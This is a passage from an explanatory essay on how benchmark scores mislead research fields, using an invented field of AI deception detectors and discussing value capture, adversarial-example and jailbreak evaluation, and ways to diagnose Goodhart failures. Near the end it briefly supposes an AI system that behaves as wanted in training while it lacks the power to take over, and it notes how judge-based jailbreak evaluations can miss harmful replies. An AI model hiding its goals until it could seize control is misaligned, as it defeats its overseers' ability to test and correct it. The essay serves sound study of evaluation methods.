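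The other laboratories now have a reason to do the same. If all 40 test 27 detectors each, the top score reaches about 84.1%, and every laboratory is back to a 1 in 40 chance of winning. They have all done more work, and the top score is further from the winning detector's true performance. Where methods differ in quality, the field can also overlook good ones. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company that could test in private overtook a rival whose models were better on average.

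Fabrication does a different kind of harm, because it adds false findings that honest researchers may build on. Its prevalence is very uncertain. In a 2002 survey cited by Richardson and colleagues, at most 0.5% of American researchers admitted to falsifying data in the previous three years. In a more recent survey of medical residents in southwest China, 46.7% said they had bought, sold or ghostwritten papers, or had let others write theirs. These results suggest that bad faith could be almost irrelevant in one field and a main cause of bad research in another, but they don't show a trend, because the surveys covered different behaviour in different places.

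## When the community's aim becomes the measure

In all four variants, the aim stays fixed, but members of a research community can also come to treat a good score as their aim, even if their methods still fail at the original purpose.

### How the aim changes

In the invented field, this could happen in four steps:

1. Members want people to catch deceptive AI systems in everyday use. They can't measure that, so they agree to compare detectors on the 1,000 transcripts.
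2. New doctoral students learn the field by downloading the transcripts and trying to beat the best score.
3. Reviewers expect a score in every paper. Someone who has spent two years studying how deployed systems mislead their users has none to report, and struggles to publish.
4. Papers begin to define deception detection as the task of labelling such transcripts correctly.

A research community can adopt the measure as its aim without any member changing their mind. If a fifth of the members leave each year and people who learned the field through the test set replace them, these newcomers make up 67% of the field after five years.

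The change can also be partial, as when American commanders in Vietnam wanted bodies to count as well as territory. Suppose members give a weight w to the score for its own sake and the rest to the original aim, G:

G_new = (1 − w)G + wM

M − G_new = (1 − w)(M − G)

A detector that scores 84% on the test set and 76% in deployment has a discrepancy of 8 points when w = 0, 4 points when w = 0.5 and none when w = 1. It gets 24% of its verdicts wrong in deployment whatever the value of w. A rival that scores 82% on the test set and 79% in deployment is better by the original aim, but once w exceeds 0.6, the first detector is better by the members' new aim and they prefer it.

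Somebody has to remember what a process was for before anyone can say, with Campbell's second law, that an indicator has corrupted it. The Texarkana contractors' claim that a higher test score was the goal caused a scandal because most people disagreed. If parents, teachers and officials had all agreed, the lessons would have been just as bad, but nobody would have complained. Replacing the aim takes the damage Campbell described a stage further, because the people who could have noticed it no longer have the standard to judge it by.

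### Rankings, indicators and personal values

Researchers in sociology, public administration and philosophy have each described how measures change what people pursue. They disagree about what exactly changes.

The sociologists Espeland and Sauder studied U.S. News magazine's rankings of American law schools. Their 2007 article is about *reactivity*, in which people change their behaviour because somebody measures it. One of the two mechanisms they identify is *commensuration*, the conversion of different qualities into amounts of a single quantity. A school that trains lawyers for rural towns may have little in common with one that trains them for banks, but a ranking places one above the other.

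The other mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two equally good schools happen to rank 40th and 50th. Applicants with better test scores choose the higher-ranked one, so a year later it has stronger students. The ranking has become more accurate because people believed it, which none of the four variants predicts.

The evidence comes largely from interviews. According to the Obermann Center (2013) at the University of Iowa, Sauder and Espeland conducted about 170 interviews with people involved in legal education. The center also reports that schools were changing their services, scholarships and even missions. Inside Higher Ed reports that a related paper drew on interviews with deans and other administrators at 75 law schools, discussions with dozens of prospective students and 15 years of admissions data.

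A changed mission is close to a changed aim. But the deans also complained, some only anonymously, that the rankings made educators focus on the wrong things. A dean who says this still holds the older aim but acts against it under pressure. The interviews are therefore better evidence that rankings changed what schools did than that they changed what deans wanted.

Dahler-Larsen (2014), in *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicators*, objects to the common phrase "unintended consequences" because it assumes that we can identify what somebody intended and that the indicator was a valid measure to begin with. He distinguishes trivial from advanced *measure fixation*. Roughly, in the trivial kind, people chase a number at the expense of a goal they could still name. In the advanced kind, the indicator has helped to define the goal, so there is no independent standard for judging how far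 they have strayed.

Dahler-Larsen calls the results *constitutive effects*. In a later article in Danish, he describes them as the ways in which evaluation shapes reality, and adds that nobody can claim to have no part in them. This fits a research community, where the same people write and review papers. The idea's weakness is that if indicators always help define goals, it is hard to say which changes of goal are bad.

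In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen starts with individuals, telling of a relative who went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than the opera or dinner.

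*Value capture*, as Nguyen defines it, happens when a person with rich and subtle values enters a social setting that offers simplified, usually quantified versions of them, and these come to dominate the person's reasoning. Citation rates are one of Nguyen's examples. The simplified versions take over because they are easier to think with and easier to use when justifying oneself to others. A researcher can defend a two-point improvement to a funder in one sentence, but might need an hour to explain why a new way of thinking about deception is promising.

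Nguyen objects that people stop working out for themselves what they value, and so stop adjusting their values to their own experience. In Nguyen's phrase, "we buy our values off the rack". Ohio State University's talk announcement, *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*, adds that outside institutions usually design these metrics for their own purposes, such as bureaucratic management.

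In the invented field, Espeland and Sauder's account would apply if the laboratory at the top of the ranking attracted the best students and so stayed there. Dahler-Larsen's would apply if "deceptive" came to mean whatever the labellers had marked as deceptive. Nguyen's would apply to a researcher who once worried about the users of AI systems and now feels a week was wasted if her score didn't rise. It would not strictly apply to her students if they learned the field through the test set, because they would never have had a richer aim to lose. A community can therefore lose its aim through turnover even if no individual's values change.

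### Adversarial examples

In research on adversarial examples, a broad concern became a precise task. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make an AI system err. Interest grew after Szegedy and colleagues showed, in a paper presented in 2014, that they could make an image classifier change its answer for a picture it had recognised. They did this by altering the pixels so slightly that people typically couldn't see the difference.

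That finding had no security purpose. Researchers then connected it with a practical worry, that attackers might fool systems that people depend on, and settled on a standard game. The attacker receives a random picture x with the correct label y, and looks for the change δ that makes the classifier's error L as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. A common choice allows each pixel to change by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. A defence's score is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right after the attacker's best change.

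The limit only roughly matches what people can see. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but it changes pixels where black meets white by 255 steps, which exceeds the limit.

#### The reasons papers gave

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty recent papers on defences that used these rules or close variants. Many presented the work as a matter of security, but they seldom mentioned a real example and almost never discussed one at length. Gilmer's team therefore took the examples that did appear and asked what an attacker would really do.

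| Example in the papers | Why the standard game doesn't fit |
|---|---|
| Altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car | It is easier to knock the sign over or put a bag over it |
| Getting malware past a detector | The author can rewrite any of the code, as long as it still works |
| Impersonating someone at a guarded door | A good disguise would fool the guard as well as the camera |
| Making a number plate unreadable to traffic cameras | Sprays and covers also work when a person checks the photograph |
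| Making a machine read a larger sum on a cheque | Ordinary forgery survives a bank teller's check better |

They could not find a compelling real case in which the attacker's change had to be invisible. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for example, can crop the video heavily, because their viewers don't mind.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken it within the standard rules for that set. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. When they instead drew a line at a random angle across each picture, they typically needed six tries to cause an error.

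Many defences also made classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures, which helps an attacker who submits such pictures until one is misclassified. If a defence raises the error rate on unaltered pictures from 5% to 12.5%, this attacker needs 8 tries on average instead of 20.

Even within the rules, the scores were unreliable. Finding the attacker's best change is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use approximate attacks, and a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Later work showed that 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. The inventors had measured the proxy incorrectly, which would have been a problem even if the proxy had matched the aim.

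According to Gilmer and colleagues, the people who introduced the metric meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, not as a measure of security itself. They hoped its solution would carry over to other problems, but the best solutions essentially optimized the metric directly and did not seem to carry over.

#### In defence of the simplified task

Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the metric, also co-authored the critique but dissents from part of it. He argues that the number of errors a classifier makes often matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. An attacker who knows a reliable way to cause errors with small changes can use it repeatedly, even if the resulting pictures would almost never occur naturally.

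Goodfellow would decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up by estimating how often attackers will appear. In an example from his earlier work, a defended classifier was better than an undefended one only if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold means the defence gained about 13 points of accuracy under attack for each point it lost otherwise.

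He also considers research on small changes useful as basic science if it reveals something fundamental about neural networks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a related reason to study them. Classifiers that outperform people on ordinary pictures can drop to random guessing under changes that would hardly affect a person, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses, whether or not a plausible attacker exists.

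Security is another argument for the task, because a classifier that fails when pixels change slightly will also fail against attackers who may change more. Robustness to small changes is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient, so a high score is little evidence that a classifier is secure.

#### What the field had solved by 2025

In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the field seven years after Gilmer's team. They report that even the toy problem of small changes remained largely unsolved after about a decade of work, and that many evaluations of defences still lacked rigour.

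By then many researchers had moved on to language models, where Rando and colleagues think the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. One example is *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and ε has no natural equivalent, because a safe model should never produce such content, whatever the input. Rando and colleagues also report that people still found stronger attacks by hand than automated methods did.

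Early studies of attacks on language models measured success by searching the model's reply for certain phrases. Later studies usually use another language model as the judge, and a defence can end up detecting the same replies as the judge. If the judge detects 80 of 100 harmful replies and the defence blocks exactly those 80, the measured success rate of attacks is zero, although 20 harmful replies get through.

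Rando and colleagues grant that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that protection against the strongest attacks has barely improved. The difference matters if attackers can keep trying. If one attempt in 1,000 works and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Gilmer's team wanted security research to use more realistic rules. Rando's team wants researchers who seek scientific understanding to return to small, well-defined problems, but accepts looser problems when the purpose is to demonstrate immediate dangers. Both teams want authors to state which purpose a paper serves, which would make it harder to justify a task on security grounds and then evaluate it only as a game.

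The field may have replaced its aim with a score. The fifty-odd papers with the same rules, and their authors' lack of interest in real systems, suggest that many researchers had stopped asking what the score was for. But a paper's introduction is weak evidence of what its authors want, and nobody was hiding the original concern. The move to language models is also evidence that the field hadn't fully replaced its aim, because the old score doesn't apply there. Rando and colleagues mention the view that researchers are finally working on real security, but researchers might also have moved because language models had become the most popular subject in AI.

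### Fewer approaches and fewer topics

If a whole discipline adopts one kind of score, research that pursues other goals may disappear. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) claim that this happened in AI. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and tracked keywords for five approaches to AI in about 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018.

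According to their history, the founders of AI never agreed on what "artificial intelligence" meant. Some wanted programs that reasoned by formal logic, while others wanted to imitate the human mind or the brain. After funding collapsed in the late 1980s, DARPA, an American military research agency, introduced benchmarks for obviously useful tasks such as machine translation. Predictive accuracy became the main sign of progress, ahead of other things scientists value, such as explanations and efficiency. Here the new aim came largely, and quite openly, from a funder with its own needs, rather than from researchers gradually forgetting their earlier aims.

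*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that discusses Koch and Peterson's work, lists several other approaches that faded quickly after the deep learning boom around 2014, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks. Koch and Peterson partly attribute this to benchmarks, which suit methods that improve reliably with more data and computing power. If only the highest accuracy earns a prestigious publication, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

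The older approaches may also have declined because deep learning was better at what people wanted done. Counting keywords can't separate these explanations, and Koch and Peterson themselves attribute the rise of deep learning to large datasets and better computers. It would help to know whether the older approaches also declined in work where accuracy matters less than being able to explain a decision.

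*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarking excludes other ideas of progress because the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems also build them and benefit from their adoption. On this account, power over evaluation gives members of a field another reason to keep a measure that no longer serves the original aim.

Outside computer science, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for narrowing in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, they used one language model to identify papers that applied AI methods and another to place papers on a map where similar papers lie close together. They took samples of AI and non-AI papers, treated them the same way, and compared how much of the map each covered. The AI papers typically covered 4.63% less of the map. The difference appeared in all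 six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Using AI looked like a good choice for individual scientists. Those who used it published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. Hao and colleagues think AI draws research towards areas with plenty of data.

Their abstract says that adopting AI "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study, but the comparison doesn't support so strong a claim. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole could have stayed almost as broad. Papers that share a method may also lie closer together on the map partly because they use similar words. Even real narrowing would not show that scientists had changed their aims. A biologist can have the same aim as before but choose a protein with more data because the tools work better on it.

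### What shared tasks make possible

Judging research without a shared score may be worse. Before benchmarks, according to Koch and Peterson, some of DARPA's programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the AI research they funded, and the researchers kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another. Managers had to judge projects by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at presentations. Researchers often showed off systems that solved puzzles or moved virtual blocks, and success on these tasks rarely carried over to harder problems. So researchers can mistake an easy task for their field's aim even without a shared measure.

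Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, it let outsiders set its agenda. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also credits benchmarks with much of that success, even though researchers broke the statistical rule of locking test sets away. It says of benchmarks, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." A shared task lets a newcomer with no reputation prove that a method works, and lets others check the claim. Gilmer and colleagues similarly concede that the number of papers on small changes shows how clear rules encourage further research.

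An aim can also change for good reasons. Members of the invented field might begin by trying to catch every false statement, then discover that deployed systems mislead people mostly by leaving things out. If they stop looking for small falsehoods and concentrate on omissions, their aim becomes narrower but better.

### Learning or replacement

A community can end up with the same written aim whether its members learned something or the score replaced their original aim, so one has to look at how they arrived at it. If they learned something, they can name the discovery that changed their minds, and it would be just as good a reason without the benchmark. The finding about omissions is such a reason. If they can say only that the test set is standard and reviewers expect it, the score has probably replaced the aim.

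Their response to a high-scoring failure can also show whether the score has become their aim. The MNIST classifier did well under the standard rules but got nothing right when only the background changed. Researchers who still wanted security would treat this as a failure and reconsider the rules. Those who had deliberately turned to basic science could explain why the background didn't matter for their question. But if researchers dismissed the attack as against the rules and kept promising security in their introductions, they would be treating the score as the aim without giving a reason for the change.

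A stronger test would be to offer the community a better measure of its old aim. Suppose companies let the invented field test its detectors on 1,000 deployed conversations for which investigators had established the truth. If members adopt the new test even though it changes the ranking, they were still treating the old score as only a proxy. If they keep using the old transcripts and can't say what is wrong with the new ones, the old score has become their aim. The leading laboratories might reject the new test just to protect their position, so the reaction of reviewers and newcomers, who have less to lose, would be better evidence.

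## Telling the mechanisms apart in a real field

When a field's top-scoring method turns out to be worse than its score suggested, researchers can't tell why from the score alone, but different causes leave different signs. The field may have picked a method that scored well by luck, gone beyond the range in which scores are informative, rewarded a shortcut, or trusted somebody who was gaming the test.

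| Mechanism | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Winners score lower on new items, but typical methods don't | Retest both on fresh items of the same kind |
| Extremal | A second measure stops rising with the score near the top | Compare the two measures across weak and strong methods |
| Causal | The gain vanishes when a suspected cue or third factor stays fixed | Even out the cue, or compare systems of equal capability |
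| Adversarial | Audited work shows smaller gains than unaudited work | Audit a random sample |
| Replacement of the aim | Members can't say what a perfect score would leave unsolved | Ask them separately |

### How the tests work

To detect noise, researchers retest the top-scoring methods on new items from the same source. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's original post on the four variants, gives the general rule of choosing by one proxy and then estimating the true value with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first one's. Researchers should also test a few randomly chosen methods on the new items. If their scores fall as much as those of the top methods, the new items are probably just harder, as the new ImageNet pictures were.

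Testing for the extremal variant requires a second measure that is closer to the aim, and methods ranging from weak to strong. If the scores contain only normally distributed noise, the second measure rises with the score in a straight line. Suppose detectors that score 75%, 80% and 85% on the invented field's 1,000 transcripts average 74%, 78% and 82% on a second test. Detectors that score 90% should then average 86%. If they average only 82%, the line has bent, and the last five points of score brought no improvement on the second test. The bend could still have another cause, such as a ceiling in the second test or a shortcut that all the top detectors have learned.

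A falling correlation among the top methods does not by itself establish an extremal failure. In the benign case described by Majka and El-Mhamdi, doubling an already high threshold roughly halves the correlation between score and aim among the selected methods, but it also roughly doubles their average advantage on the aim. Researchers should therefore check whether that average stops rising in proportion to the threshold.

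To test for a shortcut, researchers change the suspected cue and nothing else. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also suggests a way to recognise the causal variant when nobody suspects a particular cue. In that variant, the failure disappears if people only pick things that already score highly and do nothing to raise the score. The invented field could compare detectors that reached 90% without any tuning with detectors that reached it through tuning. Both groups' scores should come from fresh items, because tuning also selects for luck. If the untuned detectors do better on a second test, the tuning probably raised the score more than it improved detection.

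To test for the adversarial variant, the field could tell a random half of its 40 laboratories in advance that auditors will inspect their records of every test run. Suppose the laboratories that expect an audit report an average gain of 6 points and the others report 9. If gains within each group have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference has a standard error of about 1 point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Bad faith would explain only part of the difference, because honest researchers also check their work more carefully before an audit. Random selection matters because laboratories with something to hide would be less likely to volunteer.

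Another approach, suggested by Manheim, is to choose the measure after people have finished the work. A laboratory that has prepared only for the expected test will then score lower than usual. But participants may think this unfair, and the evaluator can choose a measure that favours friends.

An observer could test whether the score has replaced the aim by asking members of the field what would remain unsolved if a detector scored 100% tomorrow. Members who still have the original aim might mention lies by omission, or systems that deceive without instructions. If members can't name anything, the score has probably become their aim. Conflicting answers would point to a different problem, which Manheim calls an incoherent goal. The members of a committee may want incompatible things, so no measure could serve them all.

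### Which tests need the aim

The invented field could test on fresh items and run audits using only the proxy, without learning which deployed systems are deceptive. It could also remove a cue from the transcripts using only the proxy, but it would have to measure progress toward the aim to judge whether the gain was worthless.

Testing for a bend requires the aim itself or an independent second measure. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) cites a case from England's health service, which set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they had been. Some hospitals had kept patients waiting in ambulances, and some had cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency department.

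The survey showed a gap of 21 points but not its cause. Patients may have misremembered how long they waited, or counted time in the ambulance that the hospital left out. A survey of emergency patients would also miss the harm to people whose operations the hospitals had cancelled. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures without reducing them to a single score, and combining them with people's own accounts.

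Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, but they often can't observe whether they have succeeded before deployment. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score can't show that a model will do well when conditions change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make a related point about algorithms that modify the environment they work in. Tests before release can miss the effects of this feedback.

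The argument about fixed benchmarks is correct for any single benchmark, but researchers can use several. If a detector works on ten very different kinds of deception, that is some reason to expect it to work on an eleventh, though no guarantee.

Extremal and causal failures are the hardest for alignment research to detect. Noise and many kinds of cheating leave traces in test results and laboratory records, which researchers can examine before deployment. An extremal failure may appear only in systems more capable than any that exist now, so researchers can't measure it yet. A causal failure may depend on a cue that nobody has thought of, and an outside evaluator who builds transcripts in the same way may reproduce that cue.

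The adversarial variant can be just as hard to detect if the adversary is the AI system itself. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of a system with a different goal that does what people want in training, while it lacks the power to take over. Neither auditing the researchers nor testing the system on new items of the same kind would expose it.

### Dividing up a 12-point rise

Suppose a laboratory in the invented field reports that its new detector has raised accuracy from 80% to 92%. Other researchers then test the detector in three steps:

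1. On 1,000 fresh transcripts of the same kind, it scores 89%.
2. On the same fresh transcripts, after they have removed length and other suspected cues, it scores 85%.
3. On an outside evaluator's transcripts, with the same cues removed, it scores 83%.

The old detector scores 80% every time, so the 12-point rise has shrunk to 3 points. Luck may account for 3 of the 9 lost points, cues for 4 and the narrowness of the original test set for 2, but this breakdown is uncertain.

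But these shares depend on the order of the tests. Suppose the researchers had first removed the cues from the original transcripts, and the detector had scored 86%. Cues would then account for 6 points. Moving to fresh transcripts without cues would lower the score from 86% to 85%, so luck would account for only 1 point. The two effects overlap, perhaps because the detector had learned accidental patterns of length in the original transcripts, an advantage that either test would remove.

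Suppose also that the detector scores 84% on the outside transcripts with their cues left in. All of these transcripts are new to it, so once the researchers have used them, there is nothing left for a test on fresh items to remove. The three tests then have six possible orders:

| Order of the tests | Points lost to fresh items | Points lost to removing cues | Points lost to outside material |
|---|---|---|---|
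| Fresh, cues, outside | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Fresh, outside, cues | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Cues, fresh, outside | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Cues, outside, fresh | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Outside, fresh, cues | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Outside, cues, fresh | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Only the total of 9 points is the same in every row. Depending on the order, the test set's cues can be assigned 6 points or 1, so someone could choose an order to blame the cues or to defend the test set.

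Economists have the same problem when they divide a change, such as a rise in wage inequality, among several causes. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proves that if the causes interact at all, their shares depend on the order in which they are considered. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, describes how, when researchers add correlated control variables to a statistical model one at a time, the effect they attribute to each also depends on the order.

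One solution is to average over all the orders. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) do this in *Why did the Model Fail?* to explain why a model performs differently in a new environment. The average is called the Shapley value and comes from the theory of how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. In the invented example, it assigns 1.2 points to fresh items, 3.2 to cues and 4.7 to the outside material, which add up to 9 before rounding.

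Biewen objects to forcing a division where none exists. If two people can achieve something only by working together, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. He would report the effect of each change on its own, and then the interactions. In the example, the separate effects of 3, 6 and 8 points add up to 17, so the overlap is 8 points.

The useful figure depends on the decision. If the field can afford only to replace its transcripts with fresh ones, the relevant effect is 3 points. If it has already chosen the outside evaluator's transcripts, removing their cues will lower the score by only 1 more point.

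None of these calculations establishes a cause. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model's error grows by exactly the same amount whether the change is in the inputs or in the outcomes that the model predicts. Researchers therefore can't identify the cause from the increase in error alone, and also need to know how the data arise.

In the invented field, the last step is the hardest to interpret. The fall from 85% to 83% might be an extremal failure, or it might come from a cue nobody had suspected. Results for two detectors can't reveal a bend, because a straight line fits any two points. The fall could also be chance. If the outside evaluator supplied 1,000 transcripts, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

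### Is the classification sound?

Suppose an audit now finds that the laboratory secretly tested 27 versions of its detector and published the best, knowing that this would inflate the score. The points lost on fresh transcripts would then be both regressional, because they came from luck, and adversarial, because the laboratory exploited that luck. No order of tests could divide the loss between the two mechanisms, because both account for the same points.

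This overlap leads to one objection to the classification. Three variants describe a relation between proxy and aim, while the adversarial variant describes an agent with a goal. This difference makes it hard to show that the variants are mutually exclusive or that together they cover every case.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the variants "often occur together" but that "defining them individually is useful". This is a good reason to use the classification as a checklist, but it doesn't justify reporting that 30% of a field's problem is regressional and 20% adversarial. For a breakdown like that, it would be clearer to ask separately how the discrepancy arose and whether anyone exploited it.

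Even a sympathetic user of the taxonomy can find cases hard to classify. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* applies the variants to people who treat agreement as a sign of good reasoning. People tend to agree with whoever has power over them, and the essay's author classified this problem first as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. The author also thought many of the causal examples could be regressional, and that the regressional and extremal variants could look like the same error in different amounts. The essay separates those two by whether the failure occurs within the normal range of experience, which differs between people.

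Another objection is that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful. It covers a basketball player who lies about his height, a researcher who openly picks a fashionable topic and an AI system that waits for a chance to seize power. Manheim and Garrabrant partly answer this by separating adversarial misalignment from cobra effects, and they acknowledge that further dynamics remain to be explored. The breadth matters because an audit that might stop a laboratory from hiding its test runs would do nothing about a researcher who follows fashion openly.

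Critics also say that counting the "regressional" mechanism as a case of Goodhart's law stretches the law. If a proxy is as imperfect after people select on it as it was before, it has not ceased to be a good measure and no regularity has collapsed. One could widen the law to say that people who pursue a goal through an imperfect proxy often miss the goal, but this is close to a truism. A narrower version would count only failures beyond the error that people should have expected from the proxy.

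The objection is right about the original law. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the adversarial variant the primary mechanism behind that law, and the regressional variant by far the most benign of the four. But researchers still have to test for noise, because they can't attribute a fall in scores to cheating or a shortcut until they know how much of the fall is due to noise. Noise can also make strict selection harmful, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's heavy-tailed case, so the boundary between the regressional and extremal variants is not sharp.

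The distinction still matters because it can change which method people should choose. With ordinary noise, the top scorer is still the best bet. If the failure is extremal, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends an option with a high score that is still within the range where people learned to trust the score.
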